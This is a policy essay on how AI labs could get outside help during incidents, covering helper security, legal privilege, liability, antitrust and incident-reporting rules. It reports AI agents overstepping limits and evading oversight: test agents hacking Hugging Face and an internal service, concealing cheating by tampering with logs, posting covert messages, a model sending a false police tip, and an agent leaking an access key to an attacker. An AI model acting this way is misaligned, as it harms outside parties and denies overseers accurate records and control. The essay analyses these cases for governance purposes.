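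Washington looked far more open to foreign help after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 than Moscow had after the Kursk sank in 2000, but some donated ration packs sat in a warehouse instead of feeding people. That experience may also have made US officials more cautious about foreign offers after the Deepwater Horizon spill. A lab could make a similar mistake by accepting twenty engineers at once and taking its best people off the incident to brief them. It would do better to ask for two people who can read a particular kind of log.

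### What a lab could lose

The evaluator METR holds confidential material from several labs, and the way it ranks that material is a good guide to what labs fear losing. METR (2026) describes four levels:

1. Published results.
2. Unpublished results from public models, and the credentials for using those models.
3. Access to unreleased models, to models without their usual safeguards, or to a model's hidden reasoning.
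4. Information about a model's design and training, release dates and internal incidents.

An emergency helper learns about an internal incident on arrival, so even the most limited helper starts with information from METR's most sensitive level.

Model weights are not on the list, probably because evaluators normally use a model on the lab's own machines. Theft of the weights would be the worst loss for most labs, because the thief could try to remove the model's safeguards and the lab could not recall the copy. But few helpers need a copy of the weights. A forensic specialist reads records of what happened on the network, and an evaluator can query the model without having a copy. Concern for the weights is therefore a good reason to keep helpers off the servers that store them, but not to refuse help altogether.

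Training methods are harder to protect, because a helper who wants to know why a model misbehaved will soon ask how the lab trained it. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded that question. The exclusion was tolerable in an inquiry after the incident, but it could be dangerous during an incident if knowing the training methods would help responders predict what the model will do next.

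Customer data raises a different problem, because it isn't really the lab's to share. The records of a misused model may contain a law firm's contracts or a hospital's patient notes alongside the attacker's instructions. Those customers trusted one lab with their files, and many would object if a rival lab's engineers or a government agency read them. Separating the innocent records from the suspicious ones takes time, and in a large incident the lab may need outside help to do it.

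A lab risks its standing with investors and the public as soon as it asks for outside help. Helpers see what went wrong and could tell others, and investors who learn that a lab has called in a rival may conclude that the damage is worse than the lab has admitted. This gives executives a motive to wait another day in the hope that their own team will resolve the incident.

Outsiders will often find it hard to tell this motive from honest misjudgement. Google learned in July 2026 that one of its models had broken into real companies' systems in three cases, but it disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had approached it, according to a report quoted by Willison. Google said the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. This is a defensible view of how serious the cases were, but it also suited Google, and outsiders can't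 tell from the company's silence whether it held that view in July or adopted it later.

Concealment failed in Kamchatka and at Google, and a lab with hundreds of employees should expect the same. But the public hears only about concealments that fail, so nobody knows how often hiding an incident works. An executive may reasonably think the odds are better than the famous cases suggest, and so be more tempted to hide one.

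### Can a lab judge its own emergency?

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an essay posted to an online forum on 5 August 2026, argues that a lab should not be the only judge of its own incident. According to the essay, the lab has the fastest access to the technical evidence but also the strongest reasons to settle on a reassuring story, and it faces commercial, political and reputational pressure to explain itself quickly. The lab may therefore be the worst placed to judge independently what the evidence means.

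Xiyue proposes a rough timetable. In the first six hours, the lab preserves its logs, records which versions of the model were running and, where possible, pauses access. It does not yet decide what happened. By the end of the first day, it writes a preliminary report that separates what staff saw from what they inferred, and an independent evaluator with secure access to the evidence challenges the report. On the second day, more experts diagnose the problem while public officials decide what to do. On the third day, informing the public becomes part of containment.

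The essay is an early proposal that Xiyue published to invite criticism, and it rests on reasoning rather than past incidents. OpenAI's decisions to continue its hacking tests in June and July 2026 support part of the essay's argument, since an outsider with no stake in the tests might have been slower to agree to continue.

But OpenAI said the leaders of its response had underrated earlier evidence, not that they were under commercial pressure. An evaluator with only the responders' evidence would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion. Independence helps most when the outsider can also ask what is missing, as the METR and Redwood researchers did when they questioned how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts it gave them.

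The timetable also starts too late for some incidents, because it begins when the lab notices that something is wrong. OpenAI, for example, noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. Xiyue proposes agreeing on reporting thresholds in advance. That is sensible, but a low threshold would bring in evaluators for many false alarms, and a high one would leave the lab to judge the situation alone when it is most likely to be wrong.

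Xiyue's most useful point is that the experts already exist. There is no "trusted interface" connecting the lab, an independent evaluator, officials with power to act and the bodies that review their decisions. The submarine rescue office served as such an interface in 2005 for a much narrower problem. It worked partly because a trapped submarine is easy to recognise, and navies had far less to argue about once a navy had reported one.

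### Helpers can be hacked too

Labs also have a legitimate reason to hesitate, which is that outside helpers can themselves be breached. On 31 August 2026 METR disclosed two attacks on its own systems earlier in the year. In March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server that anyone could reach over the internet, and a flaw switched off the server's login page without warning. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key to a developer's public models, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credit, which the developer had given METR for free.

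METR was slow to notice the problem because its tests normally use huge amounts of computing power and produce many spurious errors. It had no investors to reassure, so the delay seems to have come mostly from failing to see how bad things were. Once staff recognised the problem, they cut off the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials and told the developer. An outside security firm, Calif, checked their findings.

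The incident in May came closer to exposing labs' secrets. Attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to advanced models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. At the time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished test results. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it contained some output from restricted models. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read private data.

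METR takes security seriously, and its account is franker than most companies would give, but it is an especially attractive target. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how those companies use them. A thief who broke into METR might learn about all four labs. If many labs relied on the same few helpers in emergencies, those helpers would become more valuable targets.

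To illustrate the added risk with invented numbers, suppose each organisation that holds a lab's secrets has an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a year. Giving five helpers permanent access would raise the total annual risk from 2% to about 11%. If the same five had access for only one week, they would add about 0.2 percentage points. People make more mistakes when they open accounts in a hurry, but even at ten times the usual risk, that week would add only about two points.

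The risk of leaks is therefore a stronger argument against permanent access than against emergency help, as long as the lab closes the accounts and the helpers delete their copies. However, permanent access lets a helper start work quickly. A lab that relies on short-term access has a smaller risk of leaks all year but will probably lose hours when it needs help.

Xiyue suggests that anyone who keeps part of an incident secret should identify the specific risk and accept a later review. The same rule would work well for refusing a helper. In May 2026, after a warning that attackers were targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public services and blocked its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A lab with an emergency that week could have cited this as a specific reason for not sending METR its records, but it would have needed a different reason to turn away every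 other evaluator.

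## What legal risks come with asking for or giving help?

A lab's lawyers may object to a helper its engineers would welcome. What the lab tells the helper could become evidence in a lawsuit against the lab. Anyone harmed by the helper's work could sue the helper. If the helper is a rival, customers or competition authorities could accuse the two companies of colluding. American law, which governs most of the leading labs, protects rivals fairly well when they help each other stop a cyberattack, but it gives much less protection to a helper who makes an honest mistake.

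### Why lawyers run breach investigations

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. A lab could withhold its lawyer's memo about a break-in, but not the server logs, which would have existed anyway.

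Attorney-client privilege doesn't normally protect an outside expert's findings, but it can if a lawyer hires the expert to help give legal advice, as *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* explains (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). Companies therefore often have a law firm hire and direct the forensic specialists after a breach. CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. It worked for OpenAI's lawyers in the same way in 2026.

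Legal privilege may not protect an outside firm's report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report that its lawyers had commissioned, partly because the forensic firm already had a contract with the bank for similar work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* warns that recent rulings have made breach documents harder to protect. Some companies have done better in court by hiring two separate consultants, one to help with repairs and one to advise the lawyers, and The Circuit Rider describes three cases in which this worked. But none of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed used two investigations for this purpose, mainly because they thought it too costly and unnecessary.

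An existing relationship lets an embedded assessor or a contracted forensic firm start quickly. Under the Capital One ruling, it also makes it harder for a lab to claim privilege by arguing that the helper came to assist the lawyers. Speed should usually take priority in a serious AI incident, because the harm may be permanent and losing privilege matters only if somebody sues.

### What the lawyers' caution does to a response

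Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. At least two of the three researchers attended, and one took notes instead of recording, which would have made people uncomfortable. The researchers later sent everyone they interviewed a summary of their findings and asked for corrections.

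None of the 23 lawyers encouraged investigators to write a final report in every case, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When investigators did write one, nearly all the lawyers helped shape the wording, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several lawyers kept security recommendations out of writing because a client would look negligent if it ignored one and then suffered a second breach.

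Some of these habits also slow the response. Many lawyers preferred a forensic firm that had never worked for the client, so the investigators had to learn the network during the emergency. At some companies, the employees who knew the systems best had to leave a call as soon as they had answered the lawyers' questions. An investigator complained that evidence could disappear "by the time you finish monkeying around with the lawyer". Most lawyers did let investigators contact the client directly about practical matters, such as getting access to a server.

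The researchers acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They also recruited many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved firms, and lawyers who depended on insurers for work were the most reluctant to put things in writing. A leading lab would probably hire a large firm whose lawyers decide case by case. OpenAI published a detailed technical report 36 days after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so legal caution does not always prevent disclosure. The study's evidence on delay is more persuasive, because investigators described specific steps that took time and explained why.

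Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers worry too much about privilege, since most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. That argument is weaker for a serious AI incident, which is more likely to end in court, but their proposed reform would still suit such an incident well. It would keep material from an incident response confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return require companies to disclose specified forensic evidence. A helper could then write down what it found and recommended, and the lab would have no legal reason to hire helpers it didn't know.

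### Who else could see what a helper learns?

Showing a privileged document to an outsider can end the privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose and may survive unless the recipient is an adversary. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives such documents to the police or a regulator can still withhold them from private plaintiffs.

An exception covers parties with a common interest, but its limits are unclear. When Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had squarely decided whether a company could use the exception to share documents with its own cyber insurer, which pays many of the bills. A rival lab would have a weaker claim. Congress has created clearer exceptions for some information that companies share under a 2015 cybersecurity law, and for the incident reports that a 2022 law requires from critical infrastructure operators.

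Lawyers often deal with this uncertainty by sharing information only by phone. Several told the researchers that the FBI understood the problem and was comfortable with oral updates. They were warier of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and often asked for anything a company had already given another agency. A lab that briefs one part of the government to get help should therefore expect questions from others. One lawyer still always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because a bad relationship with that regulator would hurt his clients more than a waiver would.

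Prosecutors and the state attorneys general who took an interest in the Hugging Face break-in can also demand information with subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. Senator Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI was only a request, but a Senate committee could follow such a letter with a subpoena. Helpers can be subpoenaed too, so investigators could demand a lab's secrets from anyone it has sent copies to.

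The Record predicted that the breach would raise questions about liability and disclosure, and pointed out that the two companies had described the break-in differently. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face wrote that the intruder first got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's data-processing system run the intruder's code. Both accounts could be accurate, since each company had seen different parts of the attack. But a plaintiff's lawyer could use the mismatch to make either company look careless or evasive, which is one reason lawyers dislike putting conclusions in writing early.

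A lab can reduce this risk and still share what helpers need. Logs, malicious files and the addresses of compromised servers are mostly unprivileged, so the lab gives up little legal protection by sharing them. It can withhold its lawyers' views on who was at fault, which helpers don't need to stop an attack. Its agreement with the helper should also require notice of any subpoena, as the utilities' non-disclosure agreement does.

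A lab will want a departing helper to destroy its copies of the lab's records, but courts can punish people who destroy relevant evidence when they expect a lawsuit. The helper may instead have to return the records to the lab's lawyers or store them securely until the legal risk has passed.

Refusing help also carries a legal risk. If a rival offered a working fix and the lab turned it down for fear of losing privilege, people harmed over the following days could argue that the lab was negligent.

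### How US law protects oil-spill responders

Helpers work quickly on systems they barely know, so they risk being held liable for mistakes. American oil-pollution law shows how a legislature can protect them. Section 1321(c)(4) of title 33 of the U.S. Code, *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, covers anyone who gives care, assistance or advice in response to a spill of oil or another hazardous substance, or to a substantial threat of one. They are not liable for cleanup costs or damages that result from what they do or fail to do, as long as they act consistently with the national spill plan or as the president directs.

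The rule has four exceptions:

- It does not protect the party responsible for the spill.
- It does not cover work under the separate federal law on toxic waste sites.
- It does not cover claims for personal injury or wrongful death.
- It does not protect a responder who was grossly negligent or engaged in wilful misconduct.

Ordinary negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Gross negligence is a much more serious failure, and wilful misconduct is deliberate wrongdoing. A crew that put a barrier in the wrong place in bad weather would probably keep its immunity, while a crew that knowingly pumped oil into a clean marsh would lose it.

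When the rule excuses a responder from paying costs or damages, the responsible party must pay them instead. If the cleanup ruins a fisherman's nets, he can still claim compensation from the polluter. This encourages people to help without making bystanders pay for responders' mistakes.

Cleanup companies had asked for broader immunity for years without success, partly because some people feared that reopening the law would lead to worse changes. According to Maritime Reporter (2016), the two exceptions that mattered to the companies were those for injuries and for gross negligence. A memorandum on Marine Link, a shipping news site, found no recorded case of a court holding a responder liable under the provision. But people had sued responders several times, alleging both an injury and gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and each responder had to pay for a defence.

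### How the cleanup companies fared in court

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, cleanup workers and coastal residents sued the companies that had helped respond, including the Marine Spill Response Corporation. They alleged that the oil and the chemicals used to disperse it had made them ill, and that the companies had ignored workers' safety.

The obvious defence was unavailable, because these were injury claims and section 1321(c)(4) excludes them. The companies argued instead that they had acted under the government's direction. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order to Show Cause* (2016) sets out the judge's reasons for accepting this:

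1. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that a private company shares the government's immunity when it does work that the government validly authorised and directed, and stays within its instructions. A company does not need its own contract with the government to qualify.
2. Officials could not be sued over policy choices such as whether to use dispersants, and the same protection extended to companies that carried out those choices.
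3. Federal law put the coordinator in command of the response. Lawsuits over actions he had ordered would obstruct that law, and might make companies "think twice" before joining another cleanup.

The companies won largely because they could prove what the government had told them to do. Officials approved a written plan for each day's work, with safety instructions, and limited where the companies could spray dispersant and how much they could use. In 2012, the court had ruled for Nalco, the dispersant's manufacturer, on reasoning similar to the third point.

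The judge gave the plaintiffs another chance to show that a company had exceeded its orders. He received 102 questionnaires, but only eleven people had answered every question on time. In February 2016 he dismissed everyone else's claims against the cleanup companies, as Marine Link's *Oil Spill Response* (2016) reports. That August, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order & Reasons* (2016) dismissed nine of the remaining eleven.

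The other two plaintiffs could continue their claims against one contractor, DRC Emergency Services. The father of Nathan Fitzgerald, a worker who died of leukaemia, said under oath that DRC had given his son no protective equipment. Federal instructions required employers to supply some for Fitzgerald's job, so DRC might not have followed its orders. Joseph Brown, a boat owner, said DRC's representatives had told him not to wear protective equipment. The judge left open whether DRC had been responsible for equipping him.

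Waldron (2016), writing in a trade magazine, welcomed the February ruling as a landmark in an article titled *The Court Does what Congress has Failed to Do*. But the plaintiffs had filed their main complaint in December 2010, so most of the claims against the companies were pending for more than five years, which is less encouraging for a company deciding whether to help in the next emergency. A large contractor can survive litigation that long, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might not.

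### Would the law protect someone helping a lab?

Suppose an independent expert helps a lab contain a runaway agent. She shuts down a server that she believes the agent is using, and a hospital loses access to its patient records. The hospital might sue her, her employer and the lab. She might argue that she owed the hospital no legal duty, but she would have no general emergency immunity.

| Possible protection | Would it cover her? |
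|---|---|
| Oil-spill responder immunity | No. It covers only oil and hazardous substances. |
| Immunity for work the government directs | Possibly, if a federal agency had valid authority, gave her instructions and she followed them. It would not cover work she did on the lab's orders. |
| Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 | Rarely. It covers unpaid individuals working for a nonprofit or a government body, and does not protect the organisation itself. |
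| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | In part. It bars some lawsuits over monitoring systems and sharing threat information, but not over damage from shutting down a server. |
| A promise by the lab to pay her legal losses | Yes, as far as the lab can pay. The hospital could still sue her. |

METR's unpaid work at OpenAI would probably have fallen outside the volunteer law, because its researchers presumably still drew their salaries.

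Immunity for work the government directs seems more promising, but the cleanup companies had a federal coordinator with clear legal command of the response. An informal request from an FBI agent might not be enough to provide it. The helper would be legally safer working under a federal official, but the lab will usually want to stay in control.

The lab and the helper may also disagree about how much to put in writing. The lab's lawyers may want as little as possible, but the cleanup companies escaped liability by producing the written orders they had received. A helper should insist on a dated record of what the lab or agency asked for, even if the lab keeps its analysis of the causes oral.

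A promise by the lab to cover the helper's losses is the most practical protection available today, and the two can agree on it in advance. But a disaster large enough to ruin the helper could also ruin the lab. A law modelled on the oil-spill rule would be better. It would excuse helpers for ordinary mistakes, make the lab pay for them, and keep the exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Because rivals may see the lab's secrets, a problem that doesn't arise in oil-spill cleanup, the law should also remove a rival's immunity if it deliberately uses those secrets to build its own products.

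### What may rivals share?

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

The Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement in April 2014 that competition law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They thought companies could exchange technical details, such as the signature of a malicious program or the internet address behind an attack, with little risk, because such details are very different from current prices or business plans. The agencies relied partly on advice the Justice Department gave in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute,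 a research body for the electricity industry.

The agencies can use a policy statement to explain how they expect to act, but customers can still sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection by exempting them from the competition laws when they exchange threat information for cybersecurity purposes or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. It does not permit them to fix prices, divide markets, or exchange customer lists or future business plans.

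Because the exemption covers "assistance", both labs would have had a good argument that it applied if OpenAI had asked Anthropic's engineers to help trace its agents through Hugging Face's network. The argument is weaker for AI emergencies that don't threaten anyone's computers. For example, a model helping someone make a biological weapon might not count as a cybersecurity threat.

The Act is also in danger of expiring. A stopgap spending package extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech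 (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

On 8 December, members of the House introduced a bill to extend the cyber information-sharing law until 19 March 2027. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, noted that the law had already lapsed a handful of times in two years. During a lapse, rivals could still rely on the reasoning in the 2014 statement, and most technical help would probably remain lawful. But a lab's lawyer will take longer to approve a call to a competitor if they first have to check whether the exemption is in force that week.

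### The lawsuit over slowing AI development

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

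According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

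The plaintiffs object to rival companies deciding together to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). To win, they will need to show that the companies made an agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same idea is weak evidence of one.

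In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them, and sought a narrow waiver from competition law for discussions about safety. According to the Associated Press, Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. Altman is right about most emergency help, which labs can give under existing law. Amodei's caution makes more sense for a joint slowdown, which would restrict what the companies sell.

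In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about this in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Agencies can issue guidance without waiting for Congress, and it leaves courts free to punish companies that use safety as an excuse for collusion. But guidance would not have prevented subscribers from filing the September lawsuit. For emergency help, it would be better to renew the narrow exemption in the 2015 Act, extend it to other serious AI incidents and add guidance with examples.

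### Why emergency help is different from a slowdown

Emergency help usually gets a competitor's service running again, so customers keep their choice of suppliers, and it ends when the incident does. An agreement to slow development, by contrast, gives customers less than competition would have, and it may last for years. Emergency help should therefore be easy to defend before a court that weighs benefits against harms, provided that the labs limit their cooperation to the emergency.

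Some arrangements that look like help would be much riskier, however.

| What the labs do | Competition risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange attack signatures or details of software flaws | Low | The information is technical, and the 2015 Act covers it while in force. |
| Lend engineers or computing power to stop a cyberattack | Low to moderate | The Act covers assistance, but visitors may see prices or release plans. |
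| Pay a helper to leave the requester's customers alone | High | The deal resembles an agreement to divide customers. |
| Agree to hold back new models | High | Customers lose products that competition would have brought them. |

The labs should take particular care over payment, because a rival that helps may want more than its costs. If the fee rises with the number of customers the helper might have won, it looks like payment for not competing. The labs could instead base the fee on staff time, computing power and delays to the helper's own work, and leave the helper free to sell to anyone. The helper's engineers should report only to the people managing the incident and stay out of their own company's pricing and product decisions for a while afterwards.

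The hardest case is a dangerous flaw that several labs' models share. The labs may need to withdraw those models on the same day, which would be both emergency help and a joint limit on what they sell. They could exchange technical evidence and then decide separately, but one lab might keep selling to win the others' customers. If a government agency had the power to issue a binding order in time, that order would solve this problem and leave the labs in a much stronger legal position than a private agreement would.

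## What can a lab's own government offer or impose?

A government can issue such an order only if it knows that something has gone wrong. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the July 2026 break-in, but it could not name the intruder, so no one could have learned from its report that an AI lab had an emergency.

### Which incidents must a lab report?

California and New York have passed laws that make large AI developers report some incidents, and the European Union has rules for developers that sell their models there.

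| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

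The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the specific deadlines come from the code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

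California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its definition of a critical safety incident matters more than its deadlines, because it covers only four kinds of event:

1. Someone obtains or alters a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
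4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The July breach apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it does not fit the first three descriptions.

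The fourth is arguable. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the company could still argue that the agents were trying to pass a test and that their behavior did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. A lab's own lawyers will decide such questions first.

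New York's law largely follows California's definitions and does not take effect until January 2027. The EU's five-day rule fits the breach better because it doesn't depend on anyone being hurt. But it may not apply, because the EU's rules mainly concern models on its market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that they had long worried reporting requirements "are insufficient", according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The states' legislators also seem to want more. On 4 September, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's, joined an Illinois legislator in asking the labs for an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported.

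### Would an earlier report have helped?

A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in July. The deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI told the public one day after linking its agents to the incident at Hugging Face. By then, a week had passed since Hugging Face shut the agents out.

Slow discovery also caused most of the delay in a smaller case. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but Anthropic had known about the tip for only a small part of that time. In another case, OpenAI's agents posted nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks.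 The company could not report the messages until it found them, and Blumenthal asked how it had missed them.

A lower threshold would have been more useful. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal services, six days before they broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report this to an agency, someone outside the company could have asked whether it was safe to resume the tests. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, an official could have compared the announcement with the report on file, and might have called OpenAI before the company's own alarm went off on 19 July. But the official would have had to see the connection, and OpenAI's own responders had failed to see how much the earlier behaviour mattered.

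Federal officials have since adopted a much lower threshold, but only as advice. On 16 October, NIST (the federal standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which helps companies and public bodies defend their networks) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

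The document defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July would almost certainly have counted as a control incident. So would an episode that Anthropic reported to the government, in which a model could not load a practice form and instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

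The agencies describe the threshold slightly differently in different places. The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", so a lab might leave out an escape that stayed on its own network.

The White House's task force on AI made a firmer demand in October, when it said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reported. The task force then asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a reporting process. It is unclear what would happen to a lab that did not report an incident. A lab may also hesitate to describe its failures to a department that buys AI systems, though reporting to one place would be better than having several agencies each hold part of the information.

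### What help could a lab get today?

In the United States, a lab with agents loose on a network would probably turn to CISA, which can send technical staff to an organisation that asks for them. The Secretary of Homeland Security can also declare a "significant incident" if a serious cyber event has happened or is imminent and ordinary resources are unlikely to be enough. CISA can then coordinate technical help from across the federal government, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. A response fund can pay for technical assistance and recovery.

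This is close to what a lab would need if its agents were attacking many companies at once. The fund could also have supported victims like Hugging Face before anyone knew who was responsible. But the law concerns cyber events, so it would be of little use if a model were helping someone make a biological weapon.

The government's plan for these emergencies assumes that the victim and the attacker are different parties. A draft update of the national plan by CISA (2024) assigns policy to one federal group and coordination of the response to another, with lead agencies for each kind of work. Under long-standing federal policy, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker and CISA leads the technical help for the victim. In July, OpenAI was the source of the attack on Hugging Face, and the same agents were also attacking OpenAI's own servers. CISA could have arrived to help OpenAI's engineers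 on the same day that the FBI arrived to question them.

CISA has also lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) said in June. They were criticising a Republican administration, but a staff count is easy to check. They still called CISA the only federal agency with the expertise and relationships to lead on AI risks. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that the agency gave its staff guidance in November on what senior officials need to know about major risks and CISA's ability to respond. This should help officials make decisions faster, but it does not make up for the lost staff.

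Even organisations that CISA has served for years find the system confusing. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from hackers, told the September hearing that operators needed a clearer federal point of contact during attacks. He also said many small and midsize utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks. If hackers with AI tools attacked many utilities during a lab's emergency, the utilities would need CISA's remaining responders more than a rich AI company would.

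The US government's main centre for testing advanced models is part of NIST. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and was almost certainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before. The centre exists to write standards and run tests. Its staff could help a lab understand what a model can do, but it has no power to order a lab to do anything.

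The October practices help labs prepare by advising them to hold drills, set criteria for incident severity, build ways to stop agents quickly and open a channel through which outsiders can report trouble. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described them as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing AI test environments. Two of the ten practices cover contacting affected parties and notifying the government, but none is devoted to asking an agency for help.

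More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. When NIST published its findings in November, the remaining work included clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

Britain has a similar division of labour. The UK AI Security Institute employs researchers who test advanced models, and labs give it access voluntarily. It could help a company such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London, by telling responders how a model was likely to behave. For help with a compromised network, a British lab would call the National Cyber Security Centre. Neither body could run the whole response to a loss of control without the other's expertise.

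### What did the labs promise the White House?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for four layers of oversight. A company should control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of its board oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

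The accord covers preventing incidents and finding weaknesses, not emergency help. It creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. The deadlines the White House announced on 3 December do not change this. Reuters reported that the six companies must form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

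The auditors could still be useful in an emergency, since they will already know a lab's systems. But an auditor that helps run the response would later have to judge work that was partly its own, so the lab might need one firm for audits and another for emergency help.

### Should an agency be able to take charge?

Some experts want the government to have much stronger powers, and their proposals apply at different stages of an incident.

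| Proposal | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| Incident regime (Ortega, March 2025) | Require notice within 24 hours, coordinate containment, investigate and order changes |
| Kill Switch Act (House bill, 2026) | Halt AI models |
| Mandatory audits (separate House bill, 2026) | Require security audits by accredited outsiders |
| Federal investigator (Arnold and Llerena, September 2026) | Compel documents and testimony after an incident |

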